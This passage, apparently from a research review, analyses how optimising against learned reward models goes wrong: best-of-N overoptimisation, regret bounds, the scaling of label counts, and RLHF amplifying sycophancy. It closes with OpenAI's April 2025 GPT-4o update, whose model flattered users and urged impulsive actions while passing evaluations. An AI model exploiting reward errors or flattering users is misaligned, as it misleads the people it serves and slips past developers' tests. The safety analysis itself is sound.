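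Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of examples of robot failure. These are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, and developers often remove them from datasets because they want robots to imitate successful behaviour. Pretraining data from the web may contain plenty of accidents, but they argue that it rarely shows a robot's particular mistakes along with human judgements of how bad they are. The models' inability to feel force or touch seems a less likely explanation, because people can judge the same behaviour without those signals.

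To test their explanation, they added examples of failure to GPT-5's instructions. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but videos were not enough for the most complex tasks. Adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples matched the tasks in the test, so they may help less with failures that nobody anticipated.

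The improvement supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Tian and colleagues didn't retrain any of the reward models with different numbers of failures, and tool use may be harder to judge from video. They also point out that bad examples are abundant and easy to produce in text. Their explanation therefore applies to language models mainly where realistic failures are missing from the data, as they might be for plausible but dangerous advice about a new drug.

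## What happens when the learned reward is optimised

Optimising against a reward model causes another kind of distribution shift, even if the prompts stay the same. A test pair usually contains two typical responses, but best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning look for the highest-scoring response. That response may be excellent, or the reward model may overrate it. The more responses these methods search, the more likely they are to find an overrated one that is too rare to appear in the test.

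### One response in 10,000

Suppose the quality of a language model's answers to a health question is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one answer in 10,000 recommends a fatal dose and has a quality of −100. The reward model ranks the other answers perfectly but gives the fatal one the highest score. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.98%, because only about two pairs in 10,000 contain the fatal answer. A test of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not including it.

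Best-of-N sampling picks the fatal answer whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.0001)^N$$

The win rate below is the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random one.

| Candidates (N) | Chance of choosing the fatal answer | Win rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 98% | 1.5 |
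| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90% | −6.6 |
| 8,192 | 56% | 44% | −54 |

Average quality peaks at about 40 candidates. With 1,000, it is far worse than with no selection, although the chosen answer still wins 90% of the time. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row.

A training set of 100,000 random pairs of such answers would contain about 20 fatal ones, perhaps enough to correct the score, while a set of 1,000 would most likely contain none. A low-data method could therefore match a baseline's average accuracy and still be much more dangerous to optimise, unless its base model already recognises fatal doses.

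### Average error and regret

Regret measures how much worse the selected responses are than those of some better policy, or way of producing responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee low regret. Error here is the squared difference between learned and true rewards, averaged over the language model's ordinary responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.01, or that one response in 10,000 is off by 1 and the rest are exactly right. The first hardly matters, but the second can ruin best-of-N sampling once N reaches the thousands.

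If ε is the root-mean-square error, their bound on the regret of best-of-N is, up to a constant factor,

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and C is large if the language model rarely writes the kind of response that the better policy would. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does grow with the square root of N.

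Ignoring logarithms, the best number of candidates N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so a developer who cuts the error ε to an eighth can safely compare about four times as many. But the developer must know ε to find the right N, and a test may miss the rare errors that make ε large.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring regret in win rates. They measure the reward model's error as the share of random pairs it ranks differently from the true reward, which is one minus its accuracy if the labels are perfect. With best-of-N, the loss in win rate from optimising the wrong reward is at most roughly N times this share. If N is chosen properly, best-of-N is close to the best any method can do with the same information.

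The guarantee is weak for current reward models. If a model misranks 10% of pairs, the bound reaches 100% with 10 candidates, so it rules nothing out. Sriraman and Block also prove that low pairwise error doesn't guarantee low regret in average true reward, because rare responses barely affect win rates. They consider win rates the more natural goal, since nobody observes a true numerical reward. That is reasonable for ordinary preferences, but in a win rate a fatal answer and a slightly dull one each count as one loss.

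Both papers propose ways to limit the damage. Huang and colleagues' method avoids relying too heavily on high scores for responses the language model rarely writes. Sriraman and Block's simpler method picks at random from the top 1/M of responses instead of taking the top one. In the fatal-dose example, picking from the top 1% keeps the chance of a fatal answer at about 1% and average quality at about 1.6, even with a very large sample. The developer still has to choose M, and a 1% chance of a fatal answer is far too high.

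Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic theoretical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an extremely capable system that optimises a fixed reward for outcomes, in a world where optimising an unrelated reward would be disastrous. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires an impractically large amount of information about what people want, unless developers limit the system's capabilities. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so a small set of labels could provide very little of this information by itself.

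### Early experiments with a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge a huge number of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each small model and used the large one to score the results.

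The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the true reward with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's responses have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the improvement has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

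Training reward models on more labels gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times didn't. Those models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the threshold may be much lower for today's base models.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data. If this were true in general, a low-data method that matched a baseline's loss would also match its robustness.

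Accuracy is a less reliable guide to the result of optimisation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, each with a different share of the training labels reversed. They treated each in turn as the true reward, optimised a language model against the other nine, and measured the results using a form of regret. The rank correlation between accuracy and these results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. On safety prompts alone, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.53.

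The best test pairs also depended on the optimisation method. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the pairs compared top responses with middling ones, and for best-of-N when they compared middling responses with poor ones. Testing more responses per prompt improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget.

A reward model can also rank responses accurately and still be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning makes slow progress if the reward model's scores for a language model's responses vary too little. A method that learns a more accurate reward model from the same amount of data therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better language model.

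### Up to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for how the number of labels affects α and β. Aouad and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with the experiment behind the square-root-logarithmic curve. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and supplied both the labels and the final scores. The team took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each, making 300 pairs per prompt.

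They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each number of labels M, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest true reward at any N and fitted

$$\text{peak reward} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

They also tried exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which each sampled response's weight rises exponentially with its learned reward. In a second set of runs, they added noise that made 33.6% of the labels differ from the true ranking. The table shows the R² of the fits.

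| Learned reward model | Best-of-N | Tilting | Best-of-N, noisy labels | Tilting, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | Not tested | Not tested |

Formulas in which the reward grows in proportion to M or its square root did much worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest model. With noise-free labels, the square-root-logarithmic form also predicted significantly better than a plain logarithm for the two larger models, but not for the smallest.

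The experiment is good evidence that extra labels bring steadily diminishing returns after optimisation, as well as in accuracy on fixed pairs. A developer who uses a tenth as many labels may lose only a modest amount of average reward.

The full version of their theoretical limit also connects the number of labels to how hard a developer should optimise. If K is the KL divergence from the original model, the improvement is at most

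$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is again the spread of the true reward and p the share of responses relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise this limit but can still exploit errors in the learned reward. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1. Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds together imply that with a hundredth of the labels, the number of candidates worth comparing falls by a factor of between 10 and 100.

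If p is a hundredth as large for a rare request, the useful number of candidates falls about a hundredfold. Developers normally use the same N for every request, so an N that gives the best average result could be far too high for rare ones. This follows from a simplified model, and the experiment didn't test it.

### What the simulated reward leaves out

Aouad and colleagues chose N using the true reward, which a developer can't do, so their curve shows the best result available with each number of labels. A developer who chose N using the learned reward, which tends to keep rising with N, could do much worse. This matters most for a reward model trained on few labels, if its true reward peaks at a smaller N.

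The datasets with fewer labels also had fewer prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A real project with 600 labels would probably spread them over hundreds of prompts and might learn much more. The low end of the curve is therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully chosen small dataset would work.

The result is an average over 128 prompts, about a third of them on coding, with no separate figure for safety. If one prompt in 50 concerned a serious danger, the test would include two or three. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, which makes an outcome like the fatal dose in the example practically impossible. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the 70-billion-parameter model's scores were skewed towards low values, but a low score doesn't measure how much harm a response would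 do.

A model that learns the judge's mistakes gets credit for them, as with Asghari and colleagues' simulator. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want.

### When people reward agreement

Sycophancy is a case where the labels themselves may be misleading. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the frequency of any behaviour. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of responses that score no higher than this one. The change in the frequency of sycophancy is

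$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring responses. Suppose 5% of responses are sycophantic. Nine tenths of these get the lowest scores, but the rest make up half of the top-scoring 1%. With two candidates, the sycophantic share of selected responses falls from 5% to 1.2%. It rises to 4.8% with 10 candidates, 32% with 100 and 50% with 1,000. A developer who tested only small values of N would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

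Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

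Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited preference labels, so more labels of the same kind would not solve the problem it describes. If people tend to prefer agreement, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will give agreement higher scores. A more data-efficient method would learn this preference from fewer labels. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement on prompts that contain a false belief, which requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the false belief. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief.

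### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to replies to their own prompts. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to an update of GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

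According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model's results before launch generally looked good in offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

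OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can pass those tests and still encourage someone's anger or a reckless decision in an ordinary conversation.

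OpenAI was using feedback from a product with a very large number of users, so this was not a low-data experiment, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that a shortage of labels caused the problem. The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward signal, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data as well. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

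The episode shows that a model can pass broad tests and please its users while getting worse in a way that matters for safety. The A/B tests were especially poor at detecting this failure because they relied on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Oh and colleagues similarly saw win rates rise while capability fell. A low-data reward model evaluated only on average accuracy and user preference could fail in the same way, and its developers would have even fewer labels to help them notice the problem.

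OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. The new tests address a failure the company now knows about. Giving more weight to expert testers could also help with failures nobody has yet thought to measure.
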